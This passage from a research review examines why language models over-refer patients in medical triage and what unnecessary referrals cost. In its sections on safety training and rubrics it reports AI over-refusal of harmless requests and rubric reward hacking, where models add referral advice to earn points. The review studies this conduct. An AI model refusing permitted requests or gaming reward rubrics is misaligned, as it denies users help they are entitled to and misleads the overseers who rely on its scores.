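| Symptoms only | 94 of 720 (13%) | 103 of 720 (14%) |

Removing the data raised over-referral slightly and tripled under-triage. In the headache test, too, shorter histories led to less urgent advice.

When information is missing, a model should also ask for it, but models in CARE-Bench seldom did. Whether a model detects a gap may depend on how the question is put. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a list of actions. Given CARE-Bench's four actions, Jev chose to ask a question in only 3 of the 37 cases that called for one. When the researchers asked it separately whether it had enough information to choose a level of care, it answered no in 36 of those 37. But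 it also answered no in about 54 of the 98 cases where the reference answer was to go ahead, so its answers only roughly separated cases that lacked information from cases that had enough.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training teaches models to continue the text they are given, but not to notice what is missing from it. Auger and Scott similarly suggest that models treat a symptom nobody mentioned as a symptom the patient does not have. This could explain both over-referral, when the missing fact is reassuring, and under-referral, when it is alarming. For example, "skipped" heartbeats sound like heart trouble if nobody mentions the normal electrocardiogram, and a brain hemorrhage can sound like an ordinary headache if nobody mentions that it came on suddenly.

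That account is plausible, though neither study tested it directly. It also leaves much unexplained, because the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test over-referred heavily even though the messages contained everything relevant to urgency.

### A low threshold

If a model has a low threshold for referral, it should rank cases well, err mostly upwards and improve when someone moves its cut-offs. The results of the psychiatric test fit all three predictions. Yamin and colleagues provide some evidence from medical cases. They used the models' probabilities and recommendations to infer how each model weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. The models generally behaved as if a missed emergency were worse, even without instructions about priorities, but how much worse varied with the model and with how long it reasoned.

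ChatGPT Health seemed to have a low threshold for recommending a doctor but a high one for recommending the emergency department, so "too low" describes only part of its behavior.

Even at the emergency boundary, the threshold explains only part of a model's errors. Yamin and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than it could have at the same false-alarm rate using the probabilities from GPT-5-mini, its reported underlying model. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the cut-off alone would probably have raised both, so the instruction seems to have made the model's advice more consistent with its own estimates as well as more cautious.

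A threshold also does not explain why models lean towards referral. One possible reason is that they confuse how serious a condition might be with how soon a patient needs to see someone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues prompted models to reason like a frontline clinician and keep those two questions apart. This prompt produced the two highest accuracies in their study, 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 88.3% for GPT-5.4. They ran it only once, and the result does not show whether the instruction to separate the two questions caused the higher accuracy.

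### A pull towards the middle of the scale

If models favor middle levels, they should recommend too much care for mild cases and too little for severe ones. The early models in the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues did both, and so did ChatGPT Health. But random rating errors alone would produce the same pattern, since errors at either end of a scale can only go toward the middle.

How often a model uses each level is a better test of bias. A careless but unbiased rater would move some second-level patients up and some top-level patients down, so would use the top level roughly as often as the nurses did. Gemini 3 Flash used it about a tenth as often, which is good evidence of a bias against the top level.

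Models may have picked up this reluctance from the way people triage. In the full set of 407,428 Boston visits, nurses put 87% of patients in the second or third level. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, describes a 2023 audit of 5.3 million emergency visits at Kaiser Permanente. Judged by what each visit turned out to require, staff over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. Despite this general lean towards urgency, they seemed reluctant to use the top level, giving it to only about two-thirds of the patients who needed life-saving treatment.

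The vignettes in the Boston test also left out the patient's appearance, whereas a nurse can see that someone is struggling to breathe or cannot walk. This lack of information may explain why the models missed some of the top-level ratings.

In the psychiatric test, the chatbots often moved patients from the second-highest level to the highest and seldom did the reverse, which contradicts the idea that models generally favour the middle levels.

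### Caution from safety training

The closest parallel to over-referral in research on safety training is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programming question, "How to kill a python process". Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse questions like this more often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists two benchmarks built to measure over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench.

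The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones looks much like the one in triage. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared several training methods. R2D made models refuse most harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that models also declined harmless questions, including medical ones, when the documents supplied with the questions contained harmful material.

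In the same way, a model might refer someone with harmless palpitations because the symptom resembles those of a heart attack. But none of these studies compared triage advice before and after safety training, so the link between safety training and over-referral is conjecture.

There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. Refusing to answer is different from answering "see a doctor", and models seem willing to answer medical questions. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) checked 1,600 answers to medical questions, some of them potentially hazardous, and found no refusals. Models that resist harmful instructions are also not always overcautious with harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a health-care robot. They refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and a model's rate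 of refusing these had almost no correlation with how often it carried out harmful ones (−0.10).

Safety training can't be the only cause of over-referral, because symptom checkers were already sending people with minor complaints to emergency departments in 2015, long before any chatbot had safety training. Safety training may strengthen a tendency that was already present in medical advice.

### Rubrics that reward referral

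Developers increasingly train models on scores from rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should or should not contain. If the rubrics reward advice to seek care and rarely penalize it when it is unnecessary, models could learn to refer by default.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric benchmark for health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds points for something desirable or subtracts them for something undesirable, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) notes that criteria can cover appropriate escalation. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes the point values because the people who set them gave no transparent reason for ranking one element above another.

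HealthBench distinguishes emergencies from other cases. You et al. used 453 of its conversations about emergency referral, in which most of the physicians had agreed on a single category. The set contained 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conversations where the need for emergency care depended on something the user had not mentioned. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would therefore do badly on these conversations.

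But HealthBench's non-emergency category does not separate people who need an appointment from people who can stay at home. Unless a criterion for the particular conversation addresses it, a model may lose no points for recommending an unneeded appointment. Models' advice also leans more towards appointments than towards the emergency department, but this is not evidence that HealthBench caused the lean. GPT-4 was in use two years before HealthBench came out, and it already referred every self-care case in the forum posts.

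The newer version, HealthBench Professional, doesn't fill this gap because it evaluates help for professionals, not advice to patients deciding whether to seek care in person. *MDIA* (2026) describes it as 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, covering work such as documentation and medical research. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark's scores take answer length into account. This could discourage padding.

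Some other rubrics are more one-sided. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores escalation on a five-point scale that draws on HealthBench. The lowest scores go to answers that miss an emergency or recommend no suitable route to care, and the highest go to prominent, unambiguous advice. No point on the scale describes escalating a case that did not need it, although raters also get a key with the correct level of care. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes instructions for making a good medical answer worse, and one suggestion is to remove the advice on when to seek professional help.

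Rubrics can change triage behavior. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that training on rubrics edited by doctors made models' triage and escalation more consistent and reduced their exploitation of vague criteria, though "more consistent" could mean more referrals or fewer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its medical models already avoided most of the behavior for which HealthBench subtracts points. Such a model can raise its score mainly by adding content that earns points, and a recommendation to see a doctor is easy to add to almost any answer.

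That last step is also conjecture. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on rubrics that differ only in whether they penalize unneeded referrals, then give both copies cases that call for self-care.

### The format of the test

Over-referral stayed common when the chatbots in the psychiatric test answered in free text, and in the ordinary chatbot answers that Reis and colleagues collected. If forced choices created the lean, it should have mostly disappeared in both cases.

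Format has a larger effect on borderline emergencies. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed only the answer instructions from the original ChatGPT Health prompts, under-triage of the four emergency vignettes rose from 17% to 35%.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such changes inside three small open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity as they processed each case. The classifier could tell very accurately whether emergency care was an accepted answer, with areas under the curve of 0.95 to 1.00, and did equally well on prompts that asked for a letter and prompts that asked for free text. The signal was weaker at the point where a model chose its letter, so the format seems to affect how models choose an answer more than how they process the case.

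The study used only 60 vignettes, and a classifier can find information that the model itself does not use. The behavioral results are still informative. With patient-style messages, requiring a letter answer lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in one model and raised it by 10 and 7 points in the other two. Most answers that changed moved by only one triage level. Answer format can change the level a borderline case receives, but its effect varies too much between models to be a likely cause of a lean that most of them share.

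### What separates the two groups of tasks

In both the emergency department and dental tests, the patients had already reached a professional, so "see a doctor" was not a possible answer. The models had to decide who should go first or which treatments someone needed, and they erred towards too little care.

In most of the tests that found over-referral, the model was advising someone at home. It could recommend an ordinary appointment, which is the conventional advice for almost any complaint. A strong default towards that advice would explain why models send people with sore throats to a doctor and also tell some people with emergencies to book a visit. It explains the psychiatric results less well, since the chatbots often recommended the emergency department rather than an appointment.

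The role in the prompt probably matters too. Harada told GPT-4o-mini to behave as a layperson and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice. The model may have been imitating ordinary people, who often take a painkiller and wait. In the test where the model over-referred so often, the prompt told it to choose the higher-risk level when unsure. These opposite instructions make the difference in results less surprising, and a single result is therefore weak evidence of a model's built-in caution.

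A third difference is how visible the danger is. Bell's palsy and blood in the urine sound alarming even when the details are harmless. The headache transcripts often lacked the details that would have sounded alarming. A user's explanation can also hide a danger. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who asks whether their chest tightness is really anxiety. The model agreed that the symptoms fit anxiety and listed warning signs that would call for emergency care. Clinicians judged this a triage mistake because the urgent advice was conditional and secondary.

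These differences are inferred from tests that varied many things at once. To measure how much the task itself matters, researchers could have the same model assess the same patients twice, first as an adviser to someone at home and then as a nurse deciding who goes first.

### Results for models released since mid-2026

The lean towards referral is probably weaker in the newest models, but it has not gone away. On MedSafe-Dx, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra escalated far fewer routine cases than GPT-5.2 and missed about the same share of serious ones. This suggests that they are better at telling routine cases from serious ones and do not just have a higher threshold for escalation, although both newer models contributed to the reference answers.

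You et al. tested two other recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off. The table gives the models' results on the HealthBench conversations and the public CARE-Bench test cases.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care at once | 137 of 139 | 135 of 139 |
| Conditional cases sent at once | 30 of 180 | 63 of 180 |
| Non-emergencies sent at once | 3 of 134 | 6 of 134 |
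| Non-emergencies given conditional emergency advice | 37 of 134 | 57 of 134 |
| CARE-Bench self-care cases given self-care | 10 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

Both models caught nearly all the emergencies and sent very few non-emergencies straight to the emergency department. They did less well on milder cases. Sol attached a conditional emergency warning to more than a quarter of the non-emergencies, and it chose self-care in fewer than half of the 24 cases that called for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model, got 11 of those 24 right.

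The CARE-Bench figures come from a small sample, and some of the wrong answers may have been questions rather than referrals. Turning reasoning off may also have made the models perform worse, though more reasoning does not always help. In a single run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two Claude models over-referred more symptoms-only cases when they reasoned at length.

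## What unnecessary referrals cost

An unnecessary referral costs little while it is only text on a screen. It leads to a needless visit only if the person follows it, and it adds a visit only if that person would otherwise have stayed at home. For $n$ people who do not need care, the number of extra visits is

$$n\times\left[P(\text{visit}\mid\text{advice})-P(\text{visit}\mid\text{no advice})\right]$$

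Vignette tests don't measure either probability. Ceney and colleagues, for instance, estimated the effect of 12 symptom checkers on British health services by assigning each recommended service its average cost and comparing the total with the cost of following national guidelines. This method relies on the doubtful assumptions that people follow the advice and that they would have followed the guidelines without it.

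### What people choose after consulting a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial run between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use a language model or their usual sources of information. Participants imagined having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups could question GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for as long as they liked. The control group mostly used search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers, which the researchers compared with the level of care three doctors had agreed on.

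Given the full scenarios, the models chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time on average. People who used the models chose it at most 44% of the time, about as often as the control group. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

The models had at most a small effect on how urgent the care people chose was. In random pairings of a GPT-4o user with a control participant, the GPT-4o user chose the more urgent care 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. No difference would give 50%. The p-value was 0.023, or about 0.07 after correcting for testing three models. The scenarios covered several dangerous conditions, including a brain hemorrhage and a blood clot in the lungs, so the study is better suited to detecting missed care than unnecessary care.

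Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, close to the models' own score. Real people evidently lose more of the models' accuracy in conversation than simulated users do.

A German trial had more mild cases. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 adults one of 27 symptom descriptions by real patients and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat themselves. Participants then saw either ChatGPT's answer or the result from Ada, a symptom checker, and chose again. The table shows how many chose correctly, with counts calculated from the percentages in their preprint.

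| Reference answer | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Non-emergency | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 |
| Self-care | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 |

ChatGPT's advice halved the number of people who correctly chose self-care, from 20 to 10. The other 103 of the 123 people who needed only self-care had already chosen more care before they saw the advice, so it added only 10 unnecessary visits.

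The harm looks larger when ChatGPT is compared with Ada, a better tool. Among people with a self-care case, 113 of 123 still wanted to see someone after seeing ChatGPT's results, compared with 77 of 122 after seeing Ada's. Most of the harm from ChatGPT's caution was therefore that it didn't correct the caution people already had.

Across all cases, 83% of the people who saw ChatGPT's answer kept their original choice, 13% chose more urgent care and 4% chose less. The preprint's counts of how often people followed correct and incorrect advice imply more changes of mind than the 50 it records. The participants had no symptoms, and someone in pain may react more strongly. They also read a finished answer instead of having a conversation, and the answer came from an early 2024 version of ChatGPT.

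### From plans to visits in Portugal

People often don't do what they tell researchers they will do. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 1,470 adults who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network. Participants reported their plans before and after the assessment. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and emailed a survey to people who had none.

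The table covers the 717 people whose original plans and later behavior are both known.

| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | none |

Only 45% of people followed the plans they stated after reading Ada's report. Choices in an online experiment are therefore a weak guide to how many visits will follow.

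In Cotte and colleagues' figures, 96 people planned to go to an emergency department, but 152 went. Of the 96, 37 changed their minds, while 93 others went without having planned to. The researchers nonetheless describe their results as a shift towards less urgent care, and they mention reduced emergency visits in their discussion.

The study can't show that Ada caused this rise, because it had no control group. Some people will have got worse during the two weeks. CUF's in-person primary care also closes from Saturday afternoon until Monday, so the emergency department is then the only place to see a doctor in person. The researchers don't know what 749 participants did. If none of them went to an emergency department, the rise would be much smaller, from at least 126 planned visits to 152.

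Most of the unnecessary emergency visits were not made on the Ada app's advice. Physicians reviewed 132 of the emergency visits and judged 37 inappropriate. Ada had recommended emergency care before only 7 of those 37. Before the other 30, it had given less urgent advice or, perhaps in a few cases, none that the researchers recorded.

These results may not carry over to general chatbots. Ada asks structured questions, and the CUF app offered appointments and video consultations right after the assessment, so easy booking may explain much of the move to primary care. The study also enrolled only people who agreed to share their report with a CUF doctor, which probably excluded many who meant to stay at home. Ten of the 11 researchers work for Ada's maker or for CUF.

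### Whether chatbots have increased emergency visits

Measurements of how general chatbots affect emergency visits are hard to find. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) covers 286 studies available by July 2025. Most of the evidence came from researchers grading chatbot answers or from people describing their own views and use. In 137 of the studies, people took part only as raters or not at all.

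Clinicians' reports fill some of this gap. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (2026), an article on a news site for doctors, collected comments from a Reddit discussion that August. An emergency medical technician described patients who had not thought they had an emergency until a chatbot frightened them. A nurse practitioner thought these were probably the same kind of patients who brought in printouts from health websites 20 years earlier. An emergency physician did not mind such visits, since patients cannot be expected to know what counts as an emergency.

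Comments from one online thread can show that these visits happen, but not how often. Clinicians also don't see the people whom a chatbot persuaded to stay at home. Not all the examples are clearly over-referrals. The article opens with a chatbot that advised emergency or urgent care for a cat bite, which is often sound advice because cat bites easily become infected.

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health advice, so even a small effect per user could matter. If one in every 1,000 made an extra emergency visit, that would be 40,000 extra visits a day worldwide. That rate is hypothetical, and chatbots could reduce visits overall if they keep more people away than they send. Randomly offering some people a chatbot and then checking everyone's hospital records would let researchers estimate the actual effect.

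### Money, time and tests

How much an unnecessary referral harms a patient depends mainly on where it sends them. An American who goes to an emergency department may face a bill many times the price of an ordinary appointment. Where care is free at the point of use, the patient still loses time and perhaps a day's wages. In the Nigerian study areas, a child whose family could not afford the trip to a hospital might get less treatment than without a referral.

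Kopka and colleagues cite estimates that directing American patients to more suitable care could save over $4 billion a year. That figure covers misdirected patients in general, most of whom decided where to seek care without a chatbot. Language models may account for a modest share, because their unnecessary referrals more often lead to an ordinary appointment than to an emergency department.

A visit can also lead to tests, and tests on healthy people produce false alarms of their own. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it. If a healthy person has $k$ independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is

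$$1-0.95^k$$

If a healthy person has a 5% chance of an abnormal result on each test, the chance of at least one abnormal result in ten independent tests is 40%. The real figure is usually lower because results from the same blood sample are partly related. A doctor will dismiss many slightly abnormal values, but some will lead to repeat tests, scans or procedures, which can involve radiation, bleeding or infection. How often this happens to people referred by a chatbot is unknown.

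Using a model inside the emergency department could also lead to more tests. The small feasibility study *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026) found that the model leaned towards admitting patients and ordering more tests than the physicians did. A model's caution could therefore affect a patient twice, first in the advice to go to the hospital and again in decisions about tests and admission there.

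Testing also makes unnecessary visits harder to recognize afterwards. In the Portuguese study, physicians judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, but considered only 55 of those 95 clinically justified. The other 40 qualified because the patient received something an emergency department provides, such as in-hospital diagnostics, treatment or admission. Some of those patients surely needed it, but under this rule an unnecessary visit can count as appropriate if the doctor orders tests.

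### Anxiety

Interviews accompanying the German trial show how advice can worry people who had felt calm. One of the 24 participants had been fairly sure the symptoms were not urgent, but was confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first, despite still thinking those diagnoses unlikely. Another decided to see a doctor quickly "before I go crazy" because there were so many possible diagnoses. Kopka and colleagues found that people who could not reconcile the advice with what they already believed often chose more urgent care.

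Worry can also produce symptoms. MDLinx describes a plausible loop in which someone with mild chest discomfort reads about dangerous causes and becomes anxious. The anxiety brings on palpitations and chest tightness, which seem to confirm the danger. Neither the article nor the interviews measured how common this is or how long the worry lasts.

Advice can also relieve uncertainty. In the Portuguese study, the share of people who did not know what kind of care to seek fell from 12.6% to 5.0% after they used Ada. The researchers did not measure anxiety, so the result does not show whether people felt reassured. An examination that finds nothing wrong may comfort someone more than a chatbot could, so an unnecessary visit sometimes benefits the patient.

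According to the emergency physician in the Reddit discussion, the worse problem is that some patients refuse to accept a reassuring examination result because a chatbot suggested something frightening, such as bleeding in a child's brain. The visit then takes longer, and the patient may still go home afraid.

### Crowding and delays for other patients

Unnecessary visits can delay other people's care, but an emergency department protects its sickest patients by seeing them first. A simple queueing model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose one team treats patients who arrive at random and always takes urgent patients next. Let $\rho$ be the share of the team's time that all patients take up, and $\rho_u$ the share that urgent patients take up. The average waits, measured in average treatment times, are then

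$$W_{\text{urgent}}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho_u}\qquad W_{\text{other}}=\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho_u)(1-\rho)}$$

If urgent patients take up 30% of the team's time and others 60%, an urgent patient waits for 1.3 treatment times and anyone else for 12.9. If 3% more non-urgent patients arrive, the team is busy 92% of the time instead of 90%, and the wait rises by 2% for urgent patients and 28% for everyone else.

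Real departments have many staff, and much of their crowding comes from admitted patients waiting for a bed, which people with minor complaints rarely need. The model also assumes that nurses recognize unnecessary visits on arrival, but someone with harmless chest discomfort may go ahead of other patients until tests rule out a heart attack.

Ambulances offer less protection, since a crew already driving one patient to the hospital cannot easily leave for another. The emergency medical technician quoted by MDLinx worried that a critical call would come in nearby while the crew was busy with a patient frightened by a chatbot. The danger is real, though the technician was describing a possible outcome, not a documented death or injury.

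Unnecessary referrals may burden family doctors' offices more than emergency departments, because models mostly send people with minor complaints to ordinary appointments. Many offices fill appointments largely in the order people book them, so an unnecessary booking can delay the appointment of someone with a more serious problem that nobody has yet recognized.

Triage software could also reduce crowding. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,543 people who entered their symptoms into a symptom checker after they had already come to a Swiss hospital. The checker would have sent 35% of them to a hospital, 57% to a doctor elsewhere, and most of the rest to a telephone service, a pharmacy or self-care. Physicians judged 17.7% of its recommendations too urgent. Under the study's main criterion,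 under-triage was dangerous if all five experts agreed that the advice was likely to put the patient at risk. No case met that criterion, but a majority of the experts agreed in four cases.

The patients did not see these recommendations, so the study does not show how many would have gone elsewhere. Most of the less urgent patients also saw general physicians in the hospital's walk-in clinic, which limits the possible savings. The study's first author founded and still runs the company that makes the checker.

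An Australian evaluation that Cotte and colleagues cite had a similar gap. The country's national online triage service recommended less urgent care to 55% of users who had intended to visit an emergency department, but the evaluation did not check where they went.

### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore advice

Hospital monitors sound many times a shift, often when nothing is wrong, and prescribing software interrupts staff with warnings. People exposed to many false alarms may respond more slowly or dismiss warnings without reading them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Critics of overcautious chatbots sometimes predict that patients who are told too often to seek care may similarly start to ignore that advice.

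Differences between the two situations should affect how fast people learn. A nurse may hear dozens of alarms in a day and can see at once whether the patient is fine. Someone at home may ask about symptoms a few times a year, each time about a different complaint, and a normal examination does not prove that the visit was unnecessary. Findings about monitors or prescribing alerts therefore cannot show how patients will treat a chatbot's advice.

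The evidence on patients is indirect. In the German interviews, one participant disregarded ChatGPT's advice to make an appointment because it was "very generic" and did not account for the symptoms already described, but this was a reaction to a single answer, not to repeated false alarms. Bean and colleagues suggest that even occasional errors could lead people to disregard a model, but their participants completed only two scenarios each. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same users through several referrals and see whether they became less likely to act on a correct one.

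If people do learn to ignore referrals, a cautious model could protect fewer of them than a more selective one. Among people who would not seek care on their own, the share of emergencies that reach care is

$$\text{sensitivity}\times P(\text{person follows the advice})$$

A model with 98% sensitivity whose advice 60% of people follow would get 59% of such emergencies into care. A model with 90% sensitivity whose advice 80% follow would get 72% into care. These compliance rates are invented, but people would have good reason to discount the advice of a model that refers almost everyone, as GPT-5.2 did in the test on forum posts.

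Some patients instead trust a chatbot's warning too much. For example, they may argue with a doctor because it suggested a brain hemorrhage, even after an examination has made a hemorrhage unlikely.

### People who would have stayed at home

The same caution can bring in people who need care and had not planned to seek it. In the Portuguese study, 54 of the 95 emergency visits that physicians judged appropriate were by people who had not originally intended to go. Cotte and colleagues did not establish that Ada changed these patients' minds. It recommended emergency care before 32 of the 95 visits, so at least 22 of the 54 people went without such advice. Others may have gone because they got worse, regardless of the app's advice.

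The German trial gives a cleaner comparison, since each person chose immediately before and after seeing the advice. After ChatGPT's answer, the number who recognized an emergency rose from 15 to 20 of 22, while the number who correctly chose self-care fell by ten. In that sample, for each additional person who decided to seek emergency care they needed, two more decided on an unnecessary visit. The improvement in recognizing emergencies was not statistically significant, and the 22 decisions probably concern only two cases. Emergencies are also much rarer among real users than the 7% in this sample, so the ratio would be less favorable for them.

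Such a benefit is clearly possible, since participants in Bean and colleagues' study tended to underestimate urgency with or without a model. But a model's general inclination to refer does not guarantee it. Two participants given the brain hemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o advised that user to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

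## When erring on the side of safety is acceptable

A triage system can nearly always miss fewer emergencies by sending more people to care. How readily it should refer people depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip. Decision theory uses that comparison to set a numerical referral threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose someone has a probability $r$ of needing emergency care. Let $C$ be the cost of an unnecessary referral and $M$ the cost of a missed case, meaning the harm that a timely referral would have prevented. If the system sends the person, the expected cost is $(1-r)C$. If it keeps them at home, the expected cost is $rM$. Referral is the better choice when $rM$ exceeds $(1-r)C$, which is the same as

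$$r>\frac{C}{C+M}$$

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the threshold for referral is a 1 in 51 chance of an emergency, or about 2%. On average, 50 of every 51 people referred at exactly that risk will turn out not to have needed it. A high share of unnecessary referrals therefore does not by itself show that the threshold is too low.

The National Academies trace this approach to papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980 on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing $B$ with $M$ and $H$ with $C$ gives the formula above.

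In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer included the option of testing, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor does nothing, above the upper one the doctor treats, and between them the doctor tests first. A chatbot's easiest test is a question, and because asking takes little effort, the chatbot should ask before it advises across a wide range of probabilities. But a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold, so there is no point in asking questions whose answers would all lead to the same advice.

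The original formula leaves out the patient's values. In the version by Djulbegovic and colleagues, the threshold doubles if the patient gives the harms of treatment twice as much weight, or if treatment prevents only half as much harm. A parent who would lose a day's pay might reasonably want a higher threshold than a retired neighbor with the same symptoms. Djulbegovic and colleagues say clinicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. The model is more useful for showing which values lie behind a threshold than for setting one.

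Decision-curve analysis, a way of evaluating medical tests, also works backwards from a threshold to the costs behind it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The method scores a test by its net benefit,

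$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $t$ the threshold. The last factor equals $C/M$, so it converts unnecessary referrals into an equivalent number of missed emergencies. Researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds because, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes, the balance of harms is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

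### Paying 368 referrals for one emergency

This example again uses 1,000 users, 20 of whom have an emergency. One system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, while a more cautious one has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 30%. The last column shows the extra unnecessary referrals that come with each increase in caution.

| Policy | Emergencies sent | Others sent | Extra unnecessary referrals per extra emergency |
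|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | |
| 95% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 19 | 392 | 21 |
| 99% sensitivity, 30% specificity | 19.8 | 686 | 368 |
| Send everybody | 20 | 980 | 1,470 |

The cautious system makes an average of about 35 unnecessary referrals for each emergency it catches, but the ratio is much higher for the last step toward caution, which catches 0.8 more emergencies and sends 294 more people who don't need to go. That step is justified only if missing one emergency is worse than making about 368 unnecessary referrals. The extra people it sends have an average risk of an emergency of 0.27%.

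In general, a move towards caution pays if

$$\frac{M}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{loss of specificity}}{\text{gain in sensitivity}}$$

where $p$ is the base rate. Here that is 49 × 0.30/0.04, or about 368. If 10% of users had an emergency, the same move would need a ratio of only 68. A degree of caution that suits older people with chest pain could be excessive for everyone who opens a chatbot.

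The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 users, measured in emergencies, for four views of how bad a missed emergency is. Sending nobody always scores 0.

| Unnecessary referrals that equal one missed emergency | 95% / 60% | 99% / 30% | Send everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20.2 | −48.8 | −78.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| 5,000 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.8 |

Someone who thinks a missed emergency is as bad as 50 unnecessary trips should clearly prefer the less cautious system. At 500 trips, the two systems are almost equal, and sending everybody becomes the best policy only above 1,470.

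Tests of language models have used far lower ratios. MedSafe-Dx weights a missed serious case seven times as heavily as an unnecessary escalation, and Yamin and colleagues tried ratios of five and ten. At a ratio of ten, both systems in the table would do more harm than good. But that ratio is surely too low for conditions that kill within hours.

### Caution that catches nobody

No value of $M$ can justify over-referral that doesn't increase sensitivity. On MedSafe-Dx, for example, GPT-5.2 escalated more cases than Claude Opus 5.5, but both missed about equally few serious cases. This shows that a better system was possible, but not that raising GPT-5.2's threshold would have been harmless.

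Caution at one level of urgency doesn't protect patients at another. ChatGPT Health recommended appointments for sore throats, but that did nothing for the asthma patients it told to wait a day or two.

Over-referral to an ordinary appointment can still be a reasonable trade-off. On the forum posts that Kopka and colleagues collected, GPT-5.2 with reasoning referred nearly everyone, while GPT-5 with reasoning was somewhat more selective. Because 71% of those people needed a professional, GPT-5.2 made only about five more unnecessary referrals than GPT-5 for each additional person it correctly referred. If 30% had needed one, it would have made about 29. Both figures are rough because the gain in sensitivity comes from a handful of answers.

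### Limits in trauma care

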